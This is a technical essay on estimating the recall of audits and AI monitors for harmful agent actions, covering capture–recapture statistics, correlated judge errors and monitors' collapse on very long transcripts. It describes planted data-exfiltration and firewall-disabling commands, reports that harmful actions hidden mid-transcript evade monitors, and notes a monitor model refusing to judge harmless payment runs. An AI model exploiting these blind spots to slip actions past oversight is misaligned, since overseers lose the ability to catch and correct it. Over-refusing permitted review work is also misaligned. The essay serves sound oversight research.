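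Coverage is easy to get wrong because testers can plant actions only in places they know about. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three real incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff noticed that they had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. If someone had planted fifty actions in the original 141,000 transcripts and the first search had found them all, measured recall would have been 1.00, but that search would still have missed the fourth incident.

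An audit that finds no natural harm can't use Mills's estimate, because zero findings multiplied by any factor is zero. In Anthropic's February report, for example, neither monitors nor employees had found any natural action that would contribute much to the serious sabotage under investigation. How reassuring such a result is depends on recall for the whole audit. If recall is 0.90 and the audit finds or misses each transcript independently, it has a 10% chance of missing a single harmful transcript and a 1% chance of missing both if there are two. If recall is 0.45, it has a 55% chance of missing a single harmful transcript, and about a 5% chance of missing all of them even if there are five.

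## What does the overlap between independent audits show about misses?

A team can also estimate misses without planting anything, by auditing the same transcripts twice and comparing the two lists of findings. Biologists count animals this way. Suppose a biologist nets 60 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 50 fish, and 30 of them are marked. Marked fish make up 60% of the second catch, so they probably make up about 60% of the fish in the lake. That puts the total at about 100 fish.

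Suppose audit A finds 60 harmful actions, audit B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. A found 30 of B's 50, so its estimated recall is 0.60, and the estimated total is 60 / 0.60 = 100 harmful actions. Together the audits found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80, so about 20 are on neither list.

In general, if A finds a harmful actions, B finds b, and they share m:

- recall of A = m / b
- recall of B = m / a
- total = a × b / m
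- missed by both = (a − m) × (b − m) / m

If the true total is N and audits A and B have recalls r and s, then on average A finds N × r and B finds N × s. If the audits are independent, they have N × r × s finds in common on average, and dividing the product of the first two numbers by the third gives N. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) traces this formula, the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, to work on wildlife by Petersen in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930.

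The estimator breaks down if the audits share nothing, and it tends to be too high if they share little. Chapman's correction of 1951 reduces the problem:

total = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

If two audits report 60 and 50 findings and share 30, the corrected formula estimates a total of 99. If they report 6 and 5 and share only one, it estimates 20, while the basic formula gives 30. The estimate of 99 has a standard error of 7.8, so the 95% interval for the total runs from about 84 to 115. The two audits together found 80 distinct issues, so they missed between about 4 and 35.

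*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied Chapman's formula to two automatic searches of 2,000 betting markets. A keyword search flagged 49 markets, a search by meaning flagged 56, and both flagged 30. The estimated total was 91, with an interval of 78 to 104, so the searches together missed about 16. The study treats this estimate as a diagnostic rather than a count because the two searches probably tended to catch the same markets.

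### What the estimate assumes

The calculation relies on four assumptions:

- The audits are independent, so B is no more likely to find an action because A found it.
- Every harmful action is equally easy to find.
- The evaluator can tell when two findings describe the same action.
- Every finding is correct.

Small matching errors have a large effect on the estimated number of misses. If the evaluator fails to match 6 of the 30 shared actions, the estimated total rises from 100 to 125 and the estimated misses nearly double, from 20 to 39.

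False findings can raise or lower the estimate. If A also makes 20 false findings that B doesn't, the estimated total rises to 133. If both audits make the same 10 false findings, the estimated misses fall from 20 to 15. Reviewers therefore need to check the shared findings too, even though agreement makes them look correct. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes using groups of AI agents to search for software flaws, records three cases in which the agents all agreed on a wrong finding.

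The least realistic assumption is that all harmful actions are equally easy to find. Suppose the true number of harmful actions is 150, of which 50 are easy to find and 100 are well hidden, and the two audits work independently within each group.

| | Easy | Hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Found by A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Found by B | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Found by both | 28 | 3 | 31 |
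| Found by neither | 3 | 68 | 71 |

An evaluator who sees only the last column's counts for A, B and both will estimate a total of 97 and about 18 misses, but the real number of misses is 71. The evaluator can't detect the error from these counts because they are almost the same as in the first example.

Estimating each group separately gives the right answers, 40 × 35 / 28 = 50 and 20 × 15 / 3 = 100. But the evaluator has to know which findings belong to which group, and three shared findings are too few for a precise estimate.

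Audits that specialise in different problems cause the opposite error, an overestimate of the total. Suppose a set of transcripts contains 50 forbidden logins and 50 disabled approval rules. Audit A finds 40 of the logins and 10 of the disabled rules, audit B finds 10 of the logins and 40 of the disabled rules, and both find 16 of the same problems. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 16, or about 156, although there are only 100. This could easily happen to a team that gives its auditors different instructions so that they find more kinds of problem.

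The estimate works if just one of the two audits finds every harmful action with equal probability. A's recall is estimated as m / b, the share of B's findings that A also found, so B's findings only need to be a fair sample of all the harmful actions. A very careful reading of randomly chosen transcripts would come close to giving such a sample, but a second quick search of the whole collection probably wouldn't.

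### Chao's lower bound

With several auditors, the evaluator can count the actions that exactly one auditor found (f₁) and those that exactly two found (f₂). If most actions were found only once, many more are probably still unseen. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound from these two counts. For k auditors:

missed by all ≥ ((k − 1) / k) × f₁² / (2f₂)

To derive it, let pᵢ be the chance that any one auditor finds action i. The expected numbers of actions found by none, one and two auditors are:

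- f₀ = sum of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ
- f₁ = sum of k × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ⁻¹
- f₂ = sum of (k(k − 1)/2) × pᵢ² × (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ⁻²

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, then gives f₁² ≤ f₀ × f₂ × 2k/(k − 1), which rearranges to the bound. The two sides are equal when every action is equally easy to find, and otherwise the expected number of misses is larger than the bound.

For the easy and hidden actions above, the bound is 19, which is correct as a minimum but far below 71. False findings can also push the result above the true value, because they often come from a single auditor and the formula squares f₁.

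*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) used the overlap between reviewers, with a small-sample correction, to estimate how many issues they could raise about a scientific paper. The reviewers of one paper raised 27 distinct issues between them, and 81% of these were each raised by only one reviewer. The estimate for a typical paper was about 90 issues. One reviewer covered 20% of the issues that anyone had raised, but only about 6% of the estimated total. The estimate excludes issues that reviewers of this kind would never mention.

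The benchmark audit by Tu and colleagues allows a rough test of the bound. Of the experts' 24 issues, 5 had an exact match from only one model and 4 from exactly two. With the same small-sample correction, the bound is about 2 missed issues, but the models missed 4.

### What software inspection found

Eick and colleagues introduced capture–recapture to software inspection in 1992, to estimate how many faults remained after several people had checked the same document. Later researchers borrowed four models from biology, which *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts by whether faults and inspectors differ:

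| | Faults equally easy to find | Faults differ |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors equally skilled | M0 | Mh |
| Inspectors differ | Mt | Mth |

The capture-recapture estimates were usually too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attributed this to assumptions that real inspections don't fully meet, and proposed a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the underestimation was substantial. The main alternative, fitting a curve to the inspection data, was even less accurate according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014).

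*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife estimator for the Mh model. Its simplest form estimates the misses as f₁ × (k − 1)/k. For the five models in the benchmark audit, this gives 5 × 4/5 = 4, which happens to be correct. For the easy and hidden actions it gives 24, which is still far too low, but that example has only two auditors.

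An evaluator can run four model auditors cheaply, since the five-model audit of 50 tasks cost less than $15. But the more often the four make the same mistakes, the less useful they are compared with four independent auditors.

### Treating the pooled findings as complete

Researchers who compare search systems usually don't estimate the total at all. At TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference run by the US standards institute NIST, many systems search one large collection for the same topics. Nobody can read the whole collection, so the organisers use a method called pooling:

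1. Take the top results from each system, often the first 100.
2. Merge them into one pool and remove duplicates.
3. Have a person judge every document in the pool.
4. Treat every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

Recall is then relative to the pool. Audits A and B have a pool of 80 harmful actions, so their relative recalls are 0.75 and 0.63. If there are actually 100 harmful actions, their true recalls are 0.60 and 0.50, and if there are 150, they are 0.40 and 0.33. A's recall is 1.2 times B's in every case, so the pool is enough to compare the two audits.

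The pool is a much less fair standard for an audit that didn't contribute to it. Suppose audit C finds 60 harmful actions, as many as A, but only 40 of them are among the 80 in the pool. Its relative recall is then 0.50, and its 20 new findings count as false positives. Anyone who reuses an old pool to test a new monitor therefore has to judge the monitor's new findings before scoring it.

Zobel (1998) measured this pool bias by removing the documents that only one system had contributed, then rescoring that system. Removing the 30 actions that only audit A found leaves a pool of 50. A found 30 of those, so its recall drops from 0.75 to 0.60. (With only two audits, this equals the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of A's recall.) Zobel concluded that TREC's comparisons between systems were reliable but that its recall figures were too high, because many relevant documents had probably never entered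 the pool. TREC drew on dozens of systems, so removing one usually changed little. The bias can be much larger for audits, because most have only two or three contributors.

Buckley and Voorhees (2004) designed a measure called bpref (binary preference) for collections with many unjudged items. It skips them and checks only whether known relevant items rank above known irrelevant ones. For an audit with R known harmful items and at least R judged harmless ones:

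bpref = (1/R) × sum over the ranked harmful items of (1 − h/R)

where h is the number of judged harmless items ranked above the harmful one, up to a maximum of R. Suppose R is 4 and a monitor's first six results are harmful, unjudged, harmless, harmful, unjudged and harmful. It never returns the fourth harmful item. The sum is 1 + 3/4 + 3/4, so bpref is 0.63. Average precision, with the unjudged items counted as harmless, is 0.50.

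When Buckley and Voorhees discarded some relevance judgements, bpref kept systems in a more stable order than average precision did. Bpref is therefore useful for comparing monitors when reviewers have judged only some of the findings. It can't measure true recall, because R, its count of relevant items, includes only the harm that somebody found, and a monitor gets no credit for finding something new.

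### Do language models miss the same things?

Problems that every auditor misses don't show up in the overlap or in the pool. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 130 language models on multiple-choice questions, after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even if they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered wrongly on one set of four-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

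Two studies from 2026 convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. They divide the number of judges by the design effect, where ρ is now the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The effective number of judges was about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Latent-class models, which also assume independent errors, and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost.

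In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) included newer models and asked them which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

The table shows how such correlations could affect capture–recapture estimates if two auditors each found 70 of 100 harmful actions.

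| Correlation between misses | Found together | Estimated misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.07 | 90 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 87 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.56 | 79 | 1 | 21 |

The most similar pair of auditors has the fewest combined findings. But because both auditors reported 61 of those 79 findings, the pair appears to have missed almost nothing.

Missing an action in a long transcript is a different kind of error from choosing the wrong answer, so these correlations may not hold for audits. The benchmark audit by Tu and colleagues is more relevant because the models had to find problems for themselves. If the five models' misses had been independent, their recall rates imply that all five would have missed about 1.2 of the 24 issues on average. They all missed 4. These numbers are small, but they also suggest that models tend to miss the same issues. In *Artificial Intelligence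 Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models listing the limitations of research papers also tended to repeat one another, while human experts generally gave different and complementary answers.

### What mixing auditors can repair

Using leading models from several companies may do little to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between those from the same company. Between leading models and small open-weight models (whose files anyone can download), the correlation was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right on only about two thirds of the pairs they judged, so as auditors they might add many false findings.

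A team can also catch more issues by accepting any auditor's finding than by requiring several auditors to agree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. An audit can accept a finding from any one model because reviewers check the findings anyway. In the benchmark audit, this approach caught 20 of the 24 issues, while three or more models agreed on only 11. However, it gives reviewers more findings to check.

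Changing the style of a prompt may do very little to reduce shared errors. Some judges compared responses directly and others rated each response first, but judges with different prompt styles shared errors about as much as judges with the same style. Changing the instructions about what to check can have a much larger effect, as it did when Xue's auditors were told to check a particular limit.

The categories available to an auditor can have the same effect. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a model that judged conversations with a coffee chain's ordering agent. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts. Its scoring rubric had no category for either problem, so it filed 113 of the notes under "brand voice". None of the notes caused a conversation to be marked as failed, because the pass-or-fail check ignored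 the judge's scores. Replacing the judge with a different model would not have fixed this.

Keyword rules make different mistakes from models. A rule that searches for a database password finds it on page 900 as easily as on page 1, but it misses any login that uses a different password. In the prediction-market study, the search by meaning found 56 markets, and the keyword search added 19 more. Because rules and models can be better at detecting different kinds of harm, a small overlap between them doesn't necessarily mean that both missed a lot.

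Human reviewers are probably the most useful addition, provided they work without seeing the models' findings. *Transect* (2026), a system for analysing agent transcripts, warns that a verifier that sees the original answer isn't making an independent assessment, even if it is a different model. Suppose a reviewer receives A's 60 findings, confirms them all and adds 5. The overlap is 60, so the estimated total is 60 × 65 / 60 = 65 and the estimated number of misses is zero, however much harm remains in the transcripts.

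## How does transcript length change recall and precision?

Few people can read a million-token transcript without a model's help, so audits of the longest runs depend on monitors, which researchers have mostly tested on much shorter transcripts. Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, note that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier test sets for monitors rarely contain any longer than 100,000. In their own tests, which included transcripts of more than 800,000 tokens, monitors missed far more harmful actions in long transcripts than in short ones. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, report that in runs longer than about 30,000 tokens, monitors gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than harmful ones.

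### Two ways of making transcripts longer

Martin and Roger call the problem "context rot" and built two kinds of long transcript to measure it. For the first kind, they added a harmful command to one of the agent's shell calls in a harmless Claude Code session. The command either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. For the second, they added harmless Claude Code sessions to the start or to both ends of transcripts from MonitorBench, a test set in which a coding agent maliciously disables a firewall.

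The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for offline monitoring. Each had to answer "true" or "false". Martin and Roger adjusted the wording for each model until that model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts.

Yang and colleagues used a simulated task in which an agent reads a user's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. They planted four kinds of wrong payment: to a misspelled address, to the wrong person for a named role, in several parts that together exceed a limit, or from a budget the user had ruled out. They lengthened the runs by inserting extra email and file searches, and paired each harmful run with a matching run without the violation.

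| | Coding transcripts | Payment transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest length | More than 800,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens and up |
| Added material | Whole harmless coding sessions | Extra email and file searches |
| Monitors | Three leading models from early 2026 | Seven older Claude models (3.5 to 4.5) |
| Monitor's answer | Yes or no | Suspicion score from 1 to 5 |
| Main measure | Share of harmful transcripts missed | Harmful runs' mean score minus harmless runs' mean score |

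A long transcript in the payment tests would be short in the coding tests, and the two studies' measures don't convert into each other. The studies therefore can't establish a common length at which monitors start to fail. Both also rely on planted actions being as easy to find as natural ones.

### More misses in long coding transcripts

On the firewall transcripts, the three models missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. We can't calculate recall from this ratio without also knowing what share of the actions a model missed in the short versions. A thirtyfold increase in misses lowers recall to 0.70 for a monitor that missed 1% of the actions in the short versions, while a doubling lowers it to 0.40 for one that missed 30%.

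Even the added shell commands, which were blatant, were much harder to find in long transcripts, and none of the models caught all of them at that length.

Recall was lowest when the harmful action was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor that didn't reason before answering caught only 5% of cases. Recall also fell for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before answering, but by much less. More reasoning usually raised recall, though a larger reasoning budget didn't help GPT-5.4 on firewall transcripts with harmless tokens added before them.

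Martin and Roger tried three remedies:

- Reminders: they inserted a note after every tool call telling the monitor to look for harmful actions. This helped with the blatant commands but not with the firewall transcripts that had 300,000 tokens of padding on each side.
- Repeated checks: they cut the transcript off after successive actions and ran the monitor on everything up to each cut. More frequent checks caught more, because the harmful action was then closer to the end of what the monitor read.
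- Training: they fine-tuned an older model, GPT-4.1, on transcripts with planted one-line commands. It improved a lot on very similar tests, but not significantly on the padded firewall transcripts. Training on invented company spending logs made it worse on those.

Repeated checks greatly increase how much text a monitor must read. If an 800,000-token transcript contains 1,000 evenly spaced actions, and the monitor rereads everything so far after each one, it reads about 400 million tokens. Ten evenly spaced checks require only 4.4 million, but they also give the monitor ten chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 2% false alarm rate, up to 20% of harmless transcripts could be flagged. The real figure would probably be lower because the checks mostly read the same text and would repeat the same mistakes.

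The study acknowledges two main limits. Each harmful action occupied a short stretch of the transcript, so harm spread over a whole run could be even harder to find. The study also didn't measure false alarm rates precisely, so it treats comparisons of one model at different lengths as more reliable than comparisons between models.

The missing false alarm rates make even the same model's results harder to interpret. A monitor might answer "false" more readily to every long transcript, harmful or not, which effectively moves its threshold. A more suspicious prompt might then restore its recall with few extra false alarms. Or the monitor might have lost the ability to tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones, and a more suspicious prompt would mostly add false alarms. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by measuring recall and the false alarm rate at each length, preferably with scores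 instead of yes-or-no answers.

The developers of these monitors have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2-to-30-fold range may be too high or too low for them, so the test is worth repeating for any monitor built on a newer model.

### Harmless payments that look suspicious

Yang and colleagues call the difference between the two mean scores the suspicion gap. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to almost nothing in runs of more than 50,000 tokens. It shrank most for the misspelled addresses and the split payments, and was small at every length for the other two kinds of violation.

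A monitor's false alarm rate can change while its suspicion gap stays the same. Suppose a monitor flags any run that scores 3 or more. If harmless runs average 1.5 and harmful ones 3.5, the gap is 2. If both averages rise by 1.5, the gap is still 2, but the monitor may now flag most harmless runs. The collapse of the gap is good evidence that the monitor had trouble telling harmful runs from harmless ones, but a company can't use it to work out how many false alarms to expect.

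Length may also not be the only cause. Between the band from 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and the next band, the share of inserted filler jumped from 10% to 47% in the runs with misspelled addresses, and from 2% to 47% in the runs with the wrong person for a role. The runs therefore became longer and much more artificial at the same point. But the gap also shrank for the split payments, where filler never exceeded about a tenth of the text, so filler can't be the only cause either.

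The monitor's general instructions may explain some of the small gaps. They included the sentence "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious", but one of the planted violations was a payment from a budget that the user had ruled out. A monitor that followed this sentence closely might give such a payment a low score at any transcript length.

Some monitors refused to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any split-payment run of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help launder money. Above 50,000 tokens, it refused 87% of runs. Refusals become misses if the audit's software records them as "not flagged", and false alarms on harmless runs if it records them as flags, so evaluators should count refusals separately.

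### Length, dilution and the threshold

The two studies could both be right. If long transcripts make harmful and harmless runs look more alike, the runs' scores move closer together, and the kind of error depends on which side of the threshold they fall. On a scale from 1 to 5 with a threshold of 3, scores that converge on 2 produce misses, and scores near 4 produce false alarms. The coding monitors had instructions tuned to produce few false alarms, which may be why their errors were mostly misses.

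*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured missed harms and false alarms on the same texts, but it tested guard models rather than general-purpose ones. Short harmful or harmless texts were inserted into Wikipedia passages to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. As inputs got longer, average recall across 15 guard models and settings fell from 73% to 23%, while the share of harmless texts correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points on average. Most guard models became less likely to flag anything, but a few increasingly gave answers that the software couldn't interpret, up to 40% of the time at the greatest length. These answers were counted as wrong, which inflated those models' false alarm rates.

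Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of length alone by filling the whole input with copies of the harmful text. Recall fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a 51-point drop in the matching test with Wikipedia filler. Most of the drop in the Wikipedia test therefore came from dilution, the harmful text's shrinking share of the input. Recall was 74% in prompts where harmful text made up at least half the words, and 32% where it made up less than 0.5%. A 200-token command makes up 0.025% of an 800,000-token transcript.

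Recall also depends on the type of filler. Average recall for six of the guard models fell from 84% to 49% when the filler was program code, and from 69% to 27% when it was real conversations. A company that audits coding agents should therefore pad its test transcripts with harmless work from its own agents.

Averages over several monitors can hide large differences between them. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on artificial agent transcripts that state the relevant request at the midpoint. The average score declined smoothly as the transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, but only two of the seven monitors got worse. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9. Scores on short transcripts did not predict which monitors would get worse on long ones.

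### Splitting a transcript into chunks

If dilution is the main problem, the obvious remedy is to split the transcript and have the monitor read one chunk at a time. The harmful command then makes up a larger share of what the monitor reads. The audit's instructions also stay close to the text being checked, which matters because instructions can lose their effect over a long task. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) tested a coding agent built on GPT-5.4-mini on a code audit with 24 fixed checks. The agent passed 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of surrounding material and 3 of 10 with about 299,000. With so few runs, a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time even if length had no effect.

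Chen and colleagues' program first checks the whole text with a guard model. If the model doesn't flag it, the program may check chunks of the text separately and flag the text if any chunk is flagged. They tested chunks of 64 to 512 words. With this method, the average F1 of six guard models rose from 65% to 82% overall and from 40% to 79% on the longest texts. Models that already handled long texts well gained little.

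More than half of the test texts were harmful, and precision would be much lower in an audit where harm is rare. With a recall of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 20%, precision falls from 0.86 to 0.06 if the share of harmful texts falls from 58% to 1.5%.

False alarms accumulate quickly when one flagged chunk is enough. With a false alarm rate of f per chunk and n chunks, the share of harmless transcripts that get at least one flag is

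1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

if the errors are independent. The table uses a rate of 1% per chunk.

| Chunks per transcript | Harmless transcripts flagged | Rate per chunk needed to flag only 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.001% |

In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same transcript, which lowers these percentages. A monitor that misclassifies a company's backup tool as data theft may flag it in 30 chunks of one transcript and never in others. But a rate of 0.01% is hard to reach, and it is as hard to measure for chunks as for whole transcripts.

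False alarms can also make recall look better than it is. A harmful transcript of 100 chunks may contain 99 harmless ones, and a monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% per chunk has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of them. Even if it missed every harmful chunk, its recall by transcript would be 0.63. Evaluators who test a monitor on chunks should count a hit only if it flagged a chunk that contains the harmful action.

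Splitting also removes context the monitor needs. If a chunk started between the creation and the deletion of the temporary folder in the billing session, the monitor would see only the deletion. Permission given at the start of a run is missing from every later chunk unless someone copies it in.

The same loss of context causes misses. If the three steps of the earlier file leak (finding, moving and publicly sharing a file) fall in separate chunks, each step may look routine. The tests with guard models can't measure how often this happens, because every planted text was harmful by itself.

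Overlapping chunks help with short episodes. If an episode fills 3,000 tokens and chunks are 10,000 tokens long, a boundary cuts through the episode about 30% of the time without overlap. If neighbouring chunks share 3,000 tokens, at least one always contains the whole episode. But a million-token transcript then needs 143 chunks instead of 100. If each harmless chunk has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the share of harmless transcripts flagged rises from 63% to 76%. No practical overlap is long enough for an episode that spans half the run.

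### Carrying evidence across a transcript

A monitor can detect harm that is spread over a run only if it can consider the relevant steps together. A simple method is to have a model update a running summary after each chunk, but the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter. If the billing agent opened the old configuration file at step 90, the summary would probably leave that out, and by step 131 the monitor would have no record of where the database password came from.

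Yang and colleagues instead had a model read the whole run and write a ledger, a short list of relevant facts such as whom the user wanted to pay and whom the agent paid. A second model then scored the ledger without seeing the run. In runs of more than 50,000 tokens, this method raised Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap from about zero to more than 1.5 for most kinds of violation.

Part of that gain probably came from better instructions. Each kind of violation had its own prompt listing the facts to collect, while the ordinary monitor had only general instructions. In an open-ended audit, nobody can write such a prompt for a violation they don't expect. In some split-payment runs, the second model also didn't recognize the pattern as harmful from the ledger's neutral list of facts. The weakest monitor, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder kinds of violation.

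Passages copied from the transcript preserve more detail than a list of facts. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) uses a method in which one model picks out suspicious steps and another scores only those steps. The effect of replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the stronger Qwen3.6-Flash depended heavily on which of these two roles it filled. The recalls below were measured at a 5% false alarm rate on 200 harmful and 200 harmless transcripts of system administration work.

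| Picks out the steps | Scores the steps | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 51% |

Most of the improvement came from a better judge of the selected steps. The judge reads little text, so a company can afford to use a stronger model there. Running the scoring stage five times and averaging the scores raised the recall of the last pair from 51% to 60%.

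All four pairs in the table also received automatically generated hints about suspicious steps. Ben-Levi and colleagues had a model classify 1,200 failures by six monitors that ran without the hints. In 621 cases, the monitor missed the harmful action entirely, and in 34 it found only part of it. In the remaining 545, it described the harm but accepted an innocent explanation or gave it too low a score. Bringing evidence together can't be expected to fix those 545, since the monitor already had the evidence. The study doesn't divide its results by transcript length, so it doesn't show whether long transcripts change these proportions.

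In both two-stage methods, the judge can't recover a harmful action that the first stage left out. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid this problem by letting the judge reread everything. Their system works in two steps:

1. A compressor model reads the whole transcript and turns it into 16 vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the evidence of risk.
2. A reader model receives the full transcript together with those vectors and decides whether it is unsafe.

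The vectors are meant to direct the reader's attention to the risky parts. Training adjusts both steps together on transcripts labelled safe or unsafe, so the compressor learns which evidence helps the reader.

Hong and colleagues compared the new system with MAGE, which keeps a running text memory, using four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On ASSEBench, a set of agent safety cases, the new system's recall was 6 to 18 points higher than MAGE's, depending on the model. With Qwen3-8B, recall was 87% for the new system, 81% for MAGE and 64% for ordinary fine-tuning. On R-Judge, where the transcripts are shorter, the new system's accuracy was at most 3 points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

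They also used another benchmark, LongSafety, to test the effect of length. As the text grew to more than 8,000 words, the new system's score fell from about 79% to 76%, while the running memory's fell from about 78% to 55%. The score is the benchmark's own "safety rate", not recall, so these figures can't be compared with the recalls above. The longest coding transcripts are also about 100 times as long as 8,000 words.

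A human reviewer can't read the 16 vectors, but can check a ledger or a set of copied passages against the transcript. An audit that uses compressed evidence would therefore need another step to find and cite the harmful action before a person could confirm it.

### Reporting recall by length

A single recall figure can hide a monitor's failure on long transcripts. Suppose an evaluator knows every harmful transcript in a test collection of 10,000 and divides the results into three bands:

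| Length in tokens | Transcripts | Harmful | Found | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 8,000 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.5% | 0.57 |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 1,500 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 2.1% | 0.54 |
| Over 500,000 | 500 | 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 10.9% | 0.24 |
| All | 10,000 | 150 | 105 | 0.70 | 1.2% | 0.47 |

The overall recall of 0.70 describes only the middle band well. It would also change if the agents took on longer tasks. If the 150 harmful transcripts were divided 30, 50 and 70 instead, overall recall would drop to 0.60 with the same monitor.

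To predict recall for a new collection, the evaluator can multiply each length band's recall by that band's share of the harmful transcripts and add the results. Using each band's share of all transcripts is an easy mistake, because those shares are known. Here that mistake would give 0.85 instead of 0.70, since long transcripts make up 5% of the collection but 27% of the harmful transcripts. The evaluator has to estimate each band's share of the harmful transcripts, for example from a random sample of unflagged transcripts in each band.

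Natural transcripts of different lengths also contain different kinds of work. Low recall on the longest transcripts might therefore come from subtler harm in long tasks rather than from length itself. An evaluator can separate the two by planting the same action in short and long versions of a transcript and varying its position, since an action near the end may be much easier to find than one in the middle. The evaluator should also run the monitor on harmless versions of every length.

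Each length band needs its own confidence interval. In the top band, the monitor found 16 of 40 harmful actions, which gives an exact 95% interval for recall of about 0.25 to 0.57. The evaluator could say with some confidence that the monitor misses many harmful actions in very long transcripts, but not whether it misses three quarters of them or fewer than half. The report should also give the length of the longest transcript tested, the number of chunks or repeated checks, and how many transcripts in each band the monitor refused to judge or received only in part. If the longest test transcript had 600,000 tokens, the top band's recall is no evidence about transcripts of two million tokens.

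## What have tested audits scored, and do the scores hold for other transcripts?

A company's own transcripts can differ from the ones used to test an audit in more than length. Several published audits have found more than 70% of the harmful items in their tests, and a few have found nearly all. But about half the items in most of these tests were harmful, while a company's transcripts may contain one harmful case in 1,000. Those cases may also involve tools, agents and kinds of harm that the tests left out.

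### What the tests measured

*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that helps a language model judge whether an agent's run was safe. The model first summarises the scenario, risk and behaviour in each record of a dataset. The program then picks about a tenth of the records as representative, and the model explains why each one's label is correct. Before the model judges a record, the program adds the most similar explained records to the prompt. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, this method reached an F1 of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.961 on the R-Judge benchmark. Those figures imply that about half the records were harmful and that recall and precision were both at least 0.93.

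*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested an audit on runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated each action as benign, suspicious or malicious, and one malicious rating or three suspicious ones flagged the whole run. The audit flagged 66 of 81 unsafe runs (81.5%) and 8 of 68 safe ones (11.8%).

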